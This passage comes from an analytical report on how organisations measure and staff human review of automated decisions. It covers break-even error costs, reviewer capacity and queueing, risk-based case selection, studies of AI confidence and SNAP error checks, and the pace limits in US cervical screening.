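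All three accuracy figures are estimates and need confidence intervals. The blind re-review that found 15 errors in 600 approvals gives 25 missed errors per 1,000, with a 95% interval of 14 to 41. A manager who saw only the 25 might see an improvement if the next sample gave 18, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy figures usually arrive later than throughput. If the re-review isn't finished, the report should mark them as pending, because omitting them would leave only the speed figures.

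Reports should also break down missed errors by severity, with serious ones on their own line. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes measures for companies that use AI in their own research, suggests a log that would supply these figures. For each piece of AI-generated work, the company would record what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with that review, and how severe any defects were. It would also record whether each defect was found during review, between review and use, or after use. In a claims office, the last two categories would separate missed errors that staff could correct before they affected anyone from those that already had.

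### The break-even error cost

Side-by-side figures don't settle whether a faster pace is worth its extra errors. For that, someone has to compare minutes with errors. Lijo declines to set a price for an error, since it depends on the work, and instead calculates the price at which the decision changes:

break-even error cost = minutes saved per case / extra missed errors per case

Faster review saves time on each case, but reviewers miss more errors, each with a later cost. Dividing the value of the total time saved by the number of additional missed errors gives the cost per error at which the saving and the added cost are equal. Health economists make a similar calculation when they divide a treatment's extra cost by the extra health it produces and compare the result with what they are willing to pay.

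In the example, reducing review from eight minutes to two saves six minutes per case. Missed errors rise by 189 in 10,000 cases, or 0.0189 per case, so the break-even point is 6 / 0.0189, or about 318 minutes per missed error. The faster pace is worthwhile only if the harm from a missed error, including the work of correcting it, is equivalent to less than about 5.3 hours of staff time.

This calculation ignores the time reviewers spend correcting the errors they catch. Reviewers who miss 189 more errors also spend no time correcting them, so if each correction takes ten minutes, the break-even point rises by ten minutes, to 328 minutes.

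Lijo applies the formula to the experiment in which business consultants used GPT-4 on a task it did badly. Those who had the model and an introduction to writing prompts saved 11.5 minutes each, but their share of wrong answers rose by 24.5 percentage points. At those rates, the time saved is lost if each additional wrong answer takes more than about 47 minutes to correct, which is longer than the whole task took without AI. Few firms could find and undo a wrong recommendation to a client that quickly.

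We don't need to put a price on errors to judge a change that makes review both faster and more accurate, as the court assistant did for law students. A slower method that misses fewer errors is worthwhile when a missed error costs more than the break-even figure.

Comparing only two distant paces can miss a better one in between. The break-even cost is about 430 minutes for going from eight minutes to four, and about 210 for going from four to two. If a missed error costs 300 minutes, two minutes is better than eight, but four is better than either. Calculating the break-even cost for each step is therefore safer.

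For the example's detection curve, Lijo also derives the pace that minimizes total minutes, counting both review time and missed errors. If each missed error counts as c minutes and correction time is ignored, this pace is k × ln(pc/k) minutes per case, provided that pc is greater than k. With c at 300, it is about 4.4 minutes, and reviewers miss 133 errors a week. If the software improved to get only 2% of decisions wrong, the pace would be about 1.6 minutes, and reviewers would still miss 133. A manager who followed this rule would use the whole improvement to save time, and the people in the queue would be no safer.

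The break-even cost is also uncertain because it is calculated from estimates. In the invented speed test, reviewers caught 81 of 100 seeded errors at eight minutes and 43 of 100 at two. With p at 4%, the break-even cost is about 395 minutes, with a 95% interval of about 300 to 590. If an error costs 2,000 minutes, the slower review is worth the extra time, but if it costs 400, the test is too imprecise to show which speed is better.

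The calculation should also include false overturns. If hurried reviewers make 96 extra false overturns a week, and each does as much harm as a missed error, the 1,000 hours saved must offset 285 extra wrong decisions instead of 189. The break-even point then falls from 318 minutes per wrong decision to about 211.

### Harms without a price and harms to other people

The formula works best when the organisation that saves the time also bears the consequences of the errors and can correct them with more work. For example, if a supplier's invoice goes to the wrong department, someone spends an hour redirecting it, which is less than 318 minutes.

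Counting only the organization's own costs fails when errors harm someone else. Suppose an insurer's reviewers miss wrong refusals, 5% of the affected patients appeal, and each appeal takes staff two hours to put right. The average missed refusal then takes up only six minutes of staff time, and in the example the insurer would minimize its costs by doing no checking. But the patients who don't appeal still pay the bill or go without the treatment, and the insurer's costs don't include their losses. The calculation has to include them, which is difficult because the insurer has little information about people who never complain.

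Some harms have no sensible equivalent in minutes. No amount of saved staff time makes up for a patient's missed cancer treatment, and the patient hasn't agreed to the exchange. Averaging the minutes lost per error is also misleading when errors differ greatly. If 188 of the 189 extra errors each waste ten minutes and the last one leaves a family without income for months, the average describes neither kind of error well.

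Organisations can set a limit on serious missed errors before they consider cost, and use the break-even figure only for errors they can fully repair. Where they still need to weigh errors against time, they can ask, for example, whether avoiding one more wrong refusal is worth 5.3 hours of a reviewer's time. Someone who represents the people affected should help to answer that question.

### A model weekly report

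The report below is for an invented team that reduced its review time from four minutes to two at the start of week 21. Throughput comes from the log. The accuracy figures pool four weeks of data because one week's sample is too small. In each four-week period, re-reviewers checked 2,400 approvals, half of them from high-harm cases, and 200 overturned decisions. The detection rate comes from 160 seeded cases per period. The in-time detection rate is the share of wrong decisions caught while their main harm could still be undone.

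The team probably missed more errors when it doubled its speed. The re-review estimate of missed errors is higher for the faster period, but the intervals for the two periods overlap, which leaves some doubt about the increase. The seeded cases remove most of that doubt because the intervals for the detection rate are well apart. The decline in accuracy would not be visible from the log alone, since the overturn rate is the same in both periods.

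**Human review of automated claims decisions, week 24**

| Measure (95% interval) | Weeks 17–20, four minutes per case | Weeks 21–24, two minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed per week | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases per reviewer-hour | 15 | 30 |
| Reviewer-hours per week | 667 | 333 |
| Overturn rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Missed errors per 1,000 approvals | 15 (10 to 23) | 26 (18 to 35) |
| Serious missed errors per 1,000 approvals | 1.6 (0.8 to 5.2) | 2.5 (1.5 to 6.1) |
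| Detection rate | 63% (55% to 71%) | 39% (31% to 47%) |
| In-time detection rate | 59% (50% to 68%) | 35% (28% to 43%) |
| False-overturn rate | 0% (0% to 0.05%) | 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%) |
| Software's wrong-decision rate | 4.0% (3.5% to 4.8%) | 4.1% (3.3% to 5.0%) |

Each week, the change saves the team 333 reviewer-hours, but the team misses about 103 more errors and makes about 96 more false overturns. If only missed errors count, the change breaks even when each one does as much harm as losing about 195 minutes of reviewer time. If a false overturn is as harmful as a missed error, the break-even point is about 100 minutes.

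Caution: these figures assume that re-reviewers found every error in their samples. The true number of missed errors is probably higher.

From week 25, reviewers will again have four minutes for each high-harm case. There are about 900 of these cases a week, so the change will take 30 more reviewer-hours a week. The head of claims and the patients' representative will decide by week 26 whether the other cases should stay at two minutes.

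## Working out how many decisions a staff can check properly

Giving 900 high-harm cases four minutes each instead of two takes only 30 more reviewer-hours a week. Giving all 10,000 cases in the invented example eight minutes each takes 1,333 hours, which many organisations don't have. Verification capacity, C, is the reviewer time available in a period for checking at the required depth. Reviewers can check every case properly only if

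N × t ≤ C

Here N is the number of cases, t is the number of minutes a proper review takes, and C is also in minutes. Naito uses the same condition for patent offices and courts. If N × t exceeds C, reviewers have to skip or rush some cases, and either way they catch a smaller share of the errors in the whole queue.

In a few fields, such as cervical screening, the law sets a maximum pace, but most organisations have to work out the time per case, t, for themselves. They should base it on the accuracy they want. On the example's detection curve, catching 85% of errors takes about 7.6 minutes, so eight is a reasonable allowance. A manager might instead take t from the log of a team that spends two minutes per case. The manager would then calculate a need for 333 hours and conclude that the team had enough staff, although it misses 61% of errors.

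Naito suggests plotting errors against daily workload in past records and keeping the workload below the point where errors start to rise. This takes little effort, but difficult cases and long shifts distort the records, so a speed test with randomly assigned time allowances is a better guide.

### From hours to people

At 35 hours a week each, 1,333 hours of reviewing would take about 38 people doing nothing else. If they spend 85% of their time on reviews, with the rest kept free for meetings and busy days, the organisation needs about 45.

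Review also creates other work. Naito counts the response to a verdict as part of the load. In a claims office, that might mean writing the reasons for an overturn and sending the case back. If this takes ten minutes for each of the 346 errors caught, it adds 58 hours a week. The weekly blind re-review of 600 approvals, at the 6.4 minutes a file estimated earlier, takes another 64 hours. Holidays and illness also reduce the hours available for review.

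| What the plan includes | Hours of work a week | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews only, no slack | 1,333 | 38 |
| Reviews at 85% use | 1,333 | 45 |
| Adding responses and re-review | 1,455 | 49 |
| Adding six weeks' absence per person per year | 1,455 | 55 |

An organisation that hired 38 people based on the first line would be understaffed from the start. The reviewers would probably compensate by spending less time on each case, which the log would record as higher throughput.

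### Why cases wait when reviewers still have time to spare

Cases can wait a long time even when there are enough hours in the week, because they don't arrive evenly. Suppose one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, and the cases arrive at random and independently of one another. Review times average eight minutes but vary widely, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The reviewer can handle 7.5 cases an hour. If λ cases arrive per hour, the average time in hours from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

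1 / (7.5 − λ)

When a reviewer is busy 85% of the time, with about 6.4 arrivals an hour, the wait is a little under an hour. With 7.0 arrivals an hour, it is two hours. With 7.4, it is ten hours, although the reviewer has only 6% more work than at 7.0. The wait grows so steeply because reviewers can't save idle time for later. Cases that pile up in a busy hour have to wait for a quiet one, and quiet hours are rare when a reviewer is nearly always busy.

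The formula gives a long-run average and overstates the wait if review times vary less than it assumes. If every review took exactly eight minutes, a case would take about 64 minutes instead of two hours at 7.0 arrivals an hour.

Sharing one queue helps much more. If 39 reviewers split the example's 10,000 weekly cases into separate queues, one each, the average case takes nearly six hours. If they share one queue, it takes about 15 minutes, because a case waits only when all 39 are busy.

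A large team with a shared queue needs little spare capacity to cope with random arrivals, but it still needs some for absences and surges. With 39 people, the team has 32 hours to spare each week. If two of them are ill for a week, it falls 38 hours, or nearly 290 cases, behind and needs more than a week to catch up. A team of 45 could keep up with six people away.

These calculations assume that reviewers spend eight minutes on each case regardless of how many are waiting. A reviewer facing 7.4 arrivals an hour could cut each review to six minutes. The average case would then take 23 minutes, including the wait, instead of ten hours, but detection would fall from 86% to 78%. A manager who watched only the queue would miss that fall. Waiting also does harm, sometimes more than a missed error would, so a team that has fallen behind may be right to speed up for a while. It should record the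 change so that nobody mistakes it for an improvement in efficiency.

### Sharing out too little time

Suppose the organisation has only 700 reviewer-hours a week, a little over half of what it needs. It can give every case 4.2 minutes, or give 5,250 cases the full eight minutes and accept the software's other 4,750 decisions unchecked. If it checks only 5,250, it can pick them at random or use a risk score, which estimates from past errors how likely each decision is to be wrong. In this example, 80% of the errors are among the 5,250 cases with the highest risk scores.

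| Use of the 700 hours | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 minutes for every case | 260 | 140 |
| 8 minutes for a random 5,250 | 182 | 218 |
| 8 minutes for the 5,250 with the highest risk scores | 277 | 123 |

Spreading the time beats random selection because reviewers catch the most errors in the first few minutes of a case. Moving four minutes from one case to another that has already had four therefore reduces the number of errors caught. Full review catches 86% of the errors in the selected cases, and spreading catches 65% of all errors, so selecting by risk score is better only if the selected cases contain more than 65/86, or about 75%, of the errors. If they contained 70%, the score would be better than chance, but the organisation would catch more errors by ignoring it and giving every case 4.2 minutes.

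The threshold depends on the detection curve. With the slow-start curve used earlier, short reviews are less useful, and a score that captures 61% of the errors is enough. With that curve and only 333 hours, even spending eight minutes on each of a random quarter of the cases would catch more errors than spending two minutes on every case, about 96 compared with about 71.

An organisation can also combine the two approaches. On the example's original curve, the best way to divide the 700 hours is to spend about 6.6 minutes on each high-risk case and 1.5 on each of the others, in which case reviewers would miss about 116 errors. If the curve started slowly instead, the 1.5-minute reviews would be almost worthless.

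The score in this example ranks cases only by the chance of an error. But a 2% chance of wrongly cutting off a family's income may deserve review before a 10% chance of a misdirected letter. When harms differ that much, it is better to rank cases by the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do.

Planners also tend to overestimate how accurately people review the selected cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which covers setting a score threshold under a limited review budget, assumes that reviewers are always right. In the example, that assumption would put missed errors at 80 instead of 123. The paper also assumes that scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the cases with a score of 5% are wrong, and recommends checking this before choosing a threshold.

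### Why the other cases still need a sample

Nobody can know that the 4,750 unselected cases contain 80 errors unless someone checks them. The share of errors the score captures could also fall, say from 80% to 60%, if the software starts making a new kind of mistake that the score doesn't detect. Reviewers would then catch about 208 errors instead of 277 and miss 192 instead of 123, but the log would show only a drop in overturns.

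Retraining the score on reviewers' verdicts may not fix this. The verdicts cover only the cases that the old score selected, so they provide no information about errors in the other cases.

The remedy is to review a random sample of the unselected cases every week. A sample of 300 takes 40 hours at eight minutes each, so reviewers have to drop the 300 lowest-ranked of the selected cases. Dropping those cases loses at most about 11 catches a week, and probably fewer, because they are the least risky in their group. Each sample would contain only about five errors, but four weeks of samples would contain about 20, enough to reveal a large decline in the score.

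### Sending reviewers where the software is weakest

Some software gives a confidence level with each answer, which can serve as a risk score. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human review this saves. Sixteen AI systems each answered questions about 750 patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Any answer below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

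GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, giving the right answer in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases, respectively. Showing that the software and clinician together were right at least 76% of the time required review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers, but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At eight minutes per review, a queue of 10,000 cases would need 523 hours of review with GPT-5.4 and 395 with Sonnet 5. The difference is a week's work for nearly four full-time reviewers.

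Sonnet 5 needed less review because its low-confidence answers were more often wrong than GPT-5.4's. The researchers aimed for 81% when setting the thresholds, to leave a margin. By their formula, an organisation that picked cases at random would need to review roughly 48% of either system's answers to reach 81%. Choosing cases by confidence therefore reduced the share needing review by about nine percentage points for GPT-5.4 and about 18 for Sonnet 5.

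A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it identifies its own doubtful cases. *Introducing READY*, a summary from Scale AI, the company behind the study, reports almost no correlation between the two across the 16 systems. Qwen-3.7-Plus had one of the lowest accuracies, but its confidence was the most informative. Someone choosing software for a reviewed process should therefore ask about this ability separately and test it on local files.

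No clinician reviewed the cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, whichever cases they received. But the cases that a system is unsure of are probably harder than average, so reviewers might need to see a larger share of cases in practice. The assumption also means that no threshold can make the result more accurate than the reviewers. According to Scale AI, every system had to send all its answers to a person by the time the accuracy target reached about 85%.

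Choosing which files to review doesn't show reviewers where in each file to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) describes a simulation suggesting that pointing them to the relevant part of a file may save more time than choosing the files. SNAP is the US programme that helps poorer households buy food. From October 2027, states with too high a payment error rate will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The threshold is 6%, counting overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. Some states could owe more than a billion dollars a year, so they are looking for ways to check cases before paying.

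The simulation used federal records of real payment errors to compare three approaches. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks the cases, and reviewers search the riskiest for errors in a few categories, such as earned income. In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies for a person to check. In combined review, people check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

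Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6%, combined review brought 26 below that level, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. Where both risk-based and combined review got below 6%, risk-based review typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as combined review.

Most of that gap comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag, that 80% of flags are real, and that the reviewer corrects 80% of the real ones. That comes to about eight minutes per corrected error. Searching one category of a case takes ten minutes and finds an error half the time when there is one. If one search in five has an error to find, each correction takes 100 minutes. Even when the simulated risk score identified exactly which cases contained errors, risk-based review took three times as long per correction, because reviewers had to search those cases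 for them.

The simulation's assumption of ten minutes per category may be too pessimistic. In a state that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, a task that would have taken 20 minutes in the simulation. Halving the simulated search time to five minutes per category cut the cost ratio from 7 to 3.5. If the pattern continued down to 2.5 minutes, the ratio would be below two. But quick checks may also catch less than half of the errors.

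Nobody has yet shown that an AI system can flag these errors as reliably as the simulation assumes. A system is also likely to miss a job that an applicant never mentions, since the documents will probably contain no trace of it. In California, reviewers reached the target by checking flags alone, using about a tenth of the staff time that risk-based review needed. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flags before they reached the target, and only ordinary searches could find the remaining errors. An organisation that adopts such a tool therefore still has to search some unflagged files.

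### When the volume keeps growing

All these calculations take N as fixed, but Naito is concerned with institutions where AI makes it easy for outsiders to submit more work, such as patent offices, courts and journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity stays the same, the time until the load exceeds capacity is

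ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

where s is capacity divided by the current load and g is the annual growth rate. At 30% growth, doubling the staff buys only 2.6 years. The 45 reviewers in the example, with a load that would fill the time of 38, would run out of slack in about eight months, and 90 reviewers would run out in a little over three years. Hiring ten people a year in addition to the original 45 would work for about two years. To keep up indefinitely, the organisation would have to expand its staff by 30% every year, reaching about 620 after ten years.

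A lower growth rate helps more. At 15% growth, each doubling of staff is enough for five years instead of 2.6. Naito therefore proposes limits on intake, including a maximum number of submissions per verified person and a cap on total reviewer time per week. Work that exceeds the cap waits for a later week. Reviewers then keep the time they need for each case, and the overload appears as a visible queue instead of undetected errors.

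The queue can still grow without limit, so somebody has to decide who waits or who gets turned away. Naito simulated a design that also made long and complex submissions costlier to file. Compared with hiring and training alone, it postponed the overload by a median of three years. After ten years, half of the demand typically still exceeded capacity, compared with 82% without the limits. Most of the inputs were assumptions, including that the time needed per submission grew by 10 to 40% a year, for which Naito acknowledges having no direct evidence. When that time didn't grow, limits on the number of submissions were enough for the full 30 years simulated.

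Limits on intake can also conflict with people's rights. A benefits office can't refuse a claim just because its reviewers are busy, the way a journal can refuse a third paper from the same author. But the office can limit how many claims software decides.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time. In the model, a growing share of work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

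An eight-minute review costs $5.33 at the $40 an hour that Chohlas-Wood assumes for benefit reviewers. If the cost of the software's decision falls from 50 cents to one cent, a reviewed decision becomes only 8% cheaper, while an unreviewed one becomes 98% cheaper. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition will push firms towards unreviewed decisions, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Those decisions would then take effect without queuing for review, so there would be no backlog to serve as a warning.

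They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine cases, and if software takes those over, fewer people will learn enough to check its decisions. This seems plausible for claims work, where experienced reviewers have usually handled claims themselves, but it is a prediction from a theoretical model.

### Tools, better software and control over the caseload

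Both arguments are open to the objection that AI will make reviewers faster too. Naito answers that a tool that multiplies capacity once only delays the problem, as hiring does. The length of the delay depends on the size of the gain. The assistant for court staff described earlier cut the time per requirement by 26%, which would offset about 14 months of growth at 30% a year. The sevenfold saving in the food-benefit simulation would offset more than seven years of growth, long enough for most organisations to plan and adapt.

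Naito's argument also fails if tools keep increasing reviewers' speed by at least the same percentage each year as the load grows. AI is improving quickly enough that this could happen. But the time saved counts only if reviewers still catch the same share of errors.

Some organisations use a second AI model to check the first. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a system that suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 articles a day at the newspaper VG. In October 2026, across the newsrooms that use the system, a second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts before a journalist saw them, though people still check the rest.

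Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers give false confidence because they tend to share the blind spots of the systems they check. The danger is greatest if the checker finds only errors that people would have found anyway. Suppose reviewers miss four of 200 easy errors and 143 of 200 hard ones. A second model that removes all the easy errors halves the software's wrong-decision rate, but missed errors fall only from 147 to 143. If the organisation then shortens its reviews because the software seems twice as good, it will miss more errors than before.

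Checking can also take less time when the reviewer already knows the facts and doesn't have to search for them. At Bergens Tidende, another Norwegian newspaper, AI writes short versions of finished articles. An editor there estimates that the reporter who wrote an article can check the short version in a few seconds to two minutes, whereas writing one by hand takes three to five minutes. Trattner points out that these are estimates, and nobody timed the work. A benefits office could send a case to the caseworker who interviewed the claimant, though that person may repeat an earlier misunderstanding.

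Better software also reduces the need for review. In the example, reviewers spend 3.9 hours for each error they catch. If the software were wrong in only 0.1% of cases, they would spend 154 hours for each error caught. Reviewing a sample would then make more sense than reviewing everything, unless the errors were very serious. The organisation would need evidence from a random sample that the error rate had fallen that far.

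Naito objects that volume may grow faster than accuracy improves. Suppose the software's error rate halves to 2% while the number of cases triples and the staff stays the same. Reviewers who had eight minutes per case now have 2.7, and they miss about 308 errors a week instead of 54. If the number of cases grows by 30% a year, the error rate has to fall by 23% a year to keep the number of wrong decisions constant.

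The growth argument is weakest where an organisation controls its own caseload. Naito excludes such cases, for example a fixed medical staff using AI for diagnosis. Making applications easier to write doesn't raise the number of households that can claim food benefits by 30% a year. Most claims offices and clinics are probably in this position, so ordinary staffing calculations should be enough for them.

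An organisation that controls its caseload can also increase it. Cigna, for instance, chose to automate refusals of small claims that it had previously found cheaper to pay. A manager who proposes to automate another 4,000 decisions a week, with eight minutes of review for each, should also have to find 533 reviewer-hours a week, or about 18 more people if each spends 85% of their working time on reviews. If the organisation won't hire them, it can automate fewer decisions, or publish how many more errors it expects to miss.

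## Cervical screening, where law limits the reviewer's pace

US law has limited how fast people may read cervical screening slides since the early 1990s. Since 2003, many of these readers have been checking areas that a machine selected. In a Pap test, a clinician collects cells from a patient's cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A trained technician, called a cytotechnologist, searches the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or might become so, though most slides contain none.

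In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on women harmed by Pap tests that laboratories had wrongly read as normal. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, recalls its headline about "cut-rate Pap mills" and describes laboratories that paid technicians by the case or set quotas of over 200 slides a day. Birdsong (2012), in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*, also reports workloads of about 200 a day or more at some of the laboratories. At 200 slides in an eight-hour day, a technician has 2.4 minutes for each.

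Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) the following year. Under the resulting regulations, a technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on them, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, describes the 100-slide limit as an absolute maximum and forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target.

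The limit is proportional to the hours worked, so someone who reads slides for four hours may examine only 50. It applies to a person's combined work at all laboratories, and laboratories must record both slides and hours. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that a laboratory with one slide a year could in theory break the rule by reading it in four minutes.

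### Counting slides that a machine has searched

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the first imaging system, ThinPrep, in 2003. The machine scans each slide and picks 22 small areas, called fields of view, based on the size and staining of the cells' nuclei. The technician looks at each field and, if all 22 seem normal, may report the slide as negative without searching the rest. If any field contains an abnormality, the technician must search the whole slide. A rival system, FocalPoint, picks ten fields.

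The machine makes no diagnosis, but a technician who stops after 22 normal fields is relying on it to have included any abnormal cells. Abnormal cells can therefore be missed because the machine never showed them or because the technician passed over them. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, cite an earlier trial in which the technician had passed over the cells in most of the misses. More time on the fields could have prevented some of those misses.

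The FDA set the limit for ThinPrep at 200 slides a day because technicians' daily rates had roughly doubled in the manufacturer's trial. But the trial had only eight technicians, and most of them read slides for well under eight hours a day. The fastest averaged about 120 slides in a little over four hours, which the manufacturer scaled up to 230 for an eight-hour day. FocalPoint received a limit of 170 in 2008 on similar evidence, from technicians who averaged less than five hours a day.

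Scaling up assumes that people read as well in the eighth hour as in the first. The trials also left out routine work such as checking the patient's history and entering results. Elsheikh (2012), who chaired an American Society of Cytopathology task force on the subject, calculated how much time each slide would get in a real day of 200 slides. Each gets 144 seconds, and handling and computer work take 91 of them. The remaining 53 seconds allow 2.4 seconds for each of the 22 fields.

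Laboratories also disagreed about whether to count a slide as half a slide, one, or more when the technician looked at the fields and then searched the whole slide. According to Gagnon (2012), federal inspectors found problems with the workload instructions for both devices. In July 2010 the FDA settled the matter in *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, which gives each kind of review a weight. The minutes below come from *Cytology Workload Issues*, a later FDA presentation (Gutierrez, 2016).

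| What the technician examines | Counts as | Minutes implied |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 |
| Selected fields, then whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 |

The total for the day still can't exceed 100. Suppose a technician examines 80 slides by their fields alone and another 40 both ways. The first group counts as 80 × 0.5 = 40 and the second as 40 × 1.5 = 60, so the technician reaches the limit with 120 slides. The implied times add up to 480 minutes, or eight hours. The rule is the capacity condition from the previous section, N × t ≤ C, with a separate t for each kind of review.

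If every slide goes through the machine and a share b also needs a full search, a technician can read at most 100/(0.5 + b) slides a day. That is about 143 slides when b is 20% and about 182 when b is 5%. A full search uses as much of the daily allowance as reading two more slides by their fields alone, so a technician under pressure to finish more slides has a reason to decide that a doubtful cell is normal. Some of the people Bredt dealt with objected that the count penalised technicians for finding abnormalities, but a full search does take extra time, and a lower weight would encourage technicians to rush the slides most likely to contain disease. Elsheikh's task force instead recommended full searches of at least 15% of slides, or twice the share that turn out abnormal if that is higher.

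### What happened when three technicians sped up

Elsheikh and colleagues tested faster reading at a laboratory in Indianapolis. Three technicians with 2.5 to 18.5 years' experience read 9,667 slides with ThinPrep over eight weeks. They worked at their usual pace for the first three weeks and as fast as they felt was safe for the next three. In the last two weeks, they aimed to work about 15% faster still. Other technicians rescreened every slide.

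| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides searched in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False negatives | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The false-negative figures are shares of abnormal slides, or 1 − d in this report's notation. They are based on 11 missed abnormalities at the usual pace and 21 at the fastest, and a gap that size could arise by chance about 8% of the time. The paper also reports a stronger result, which comes from tripling both counts because rescreening finds only about 30% of misses. Tripling is a fair way to estimate the true number of misses, and it raises the shares to very roughly 10% and 18%. But it adds no new observations, so it can't make the difference more certain.

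The fall in abnormal reports is better evidence, although the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The 8.3% rate is published with a count of 300 abnormal slides, but 300 is 9.7% of the 3,107 read in the last phase. The counts for the individual technicians add up to 267, or 8.6%. If those counts are right, the fall is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less clear-cut than the paper reports.

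Another result suggests that the technicians had become less willing to call a cell abnormal. High-risk types of human papillomavirus can cause cervical cancer, and the share of slides labelled "atypical" (the mildest abnormal category) that tested positive for them rose from 48% to 59%. The technicians were probably reporting the clearer cases and passing the doubtful ones. In interviews afterwards, they described doing this, saying they had stopped glancing beyond the selected fields and begun to ignore subtle signs that would normally have led to a full search. Two used a timer. They were sometimes going so fast that they couldn't tell whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or one from two slides back.

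The researchers had told the reviewers that they had no quota, but the reviewers set one for themselves. They said they felt guilty for thinking less about the patients and couldn't have kept up the pace routinely.

The study was small, with three people over eight weeks, and the fast phase always came last, so tiredness may have added to the effect. The technicians also knew that somebody would check every slide, which may have made them less careful. A second study, which Elsheikh describes, used the same design with three technicians and the FocalPoint system. Time per slide fell from 5.5 to 3.7 minutes, full searches halved, and abnormal reports dropped from 15.5% to 10.5%. Two laboratories using different machines found similar results, so a real loss of accuracy is likely, though its size is uncertain.

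The legal limit would have allowed the Indianapolis technicians' fastest pace. At that pace, they screened 118.5 slides a day, which count as about 83 under the FDA's method. The law allows about 84 in the 6.7 hours a day they spent screening.

### The accuracy checks that go with the limit

Besides limiting pace, CLIA requires a supervisor or an experienced technician to rescreen at least 10% of the cases read as negative before the laboratory reports the results. The sample has to include both random cases and patients at higher than average risk. A senior specialist, usually a pathologist, reviews every slide that a technician reads as abnormal. Laboratories therefore check every abnormal reading for false alarms, but only a sample of negative readings for missed abnormalities.

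The five-year look-back applies when a laboratory finds cancer or a high-grade lesion, the kind most likely to become cancer. The laboratory must then re-examine all of that patient's negative slides from the past five years that it still holds. If it finds a mistake that affects the patient's current care, it must tell the doctor and correct the report. This finds serious misses efficiently, because these patients' old slides are far more likely than random slides to contain one. But it can't give an error rate for the whole queue, for much the same reason that appeals can't. The person re-examining the slides also knows that the patient is now ill, which makes a doubtful cell look more suspicious than it would have at the time. Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart (2008), in *Informatics applied to cytology*, note that laboratories have worried about legal liability for what the look-back finds.

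A supervisor sets each technician's limit, at or below 100 slides a day, based on the results of the 10% rescreen and on how often the specialist disagreed with the technician's abnormal readings. The supervisor must reassess the limit at least every six months. This is a rare example of a rule that makes a reviewer's permitted speed depend on measured accuracy.

However, a 10% sample gives a supervisor little evidence of a technician's accuracy. Suppose a technician reads 80 slides a day for 120 days, or 9,600 in all. At the rates in the Indianapolis study, rescreening a tenth of them would find about four misses if the technician worked at the usual pace and six or seven at the fastest. Chance could easily produce that difference. Bredt estimated that between 95% and 99% of technicians had a personal limit of 100 slides a day, the legal maximum. Perhaps nearly all of them could read that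 many accurately, but a supervisor would have had trouble showing that any could not.

Laboratories can instead give every negative slide a quick second look. Pantanowitz and colleagues report that in several studies this caught misses more efficiently than a full rescreen of 10%, which fits the earlier finding that the first moments of a search are the most productive. They add that it may be impractical for a large laboratory or one short of staff.

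### Objections to the number

The figure of 100 never had much evidence behind it. Gutierrez describes it as "expert consensus opinion", and Birdsong says there was no robust data, although some limit was clearly needed. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the UK. This range suggests that other countries also lacked firm evidence for a single number, or that they wanted different levels of accuracy.

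Some evidence suggests that 100 is too high. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* (2013) reanalyses three large trials that compared machine-assisted with manual reading. Machine-assisted reading was only 81% as sensitive to abnormalities as manual reading by technicians who read no more than 50 slides a day and spent at least six minutes on each. Machine-assisted reading may therefore have done better in other comparisons partly because the manual readers were hurried. Elsheikh's task force recommended that laboratories using imaging systems average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count, and that nobody screen for more than seven hours. Four professional societies endorsed these recommendations.

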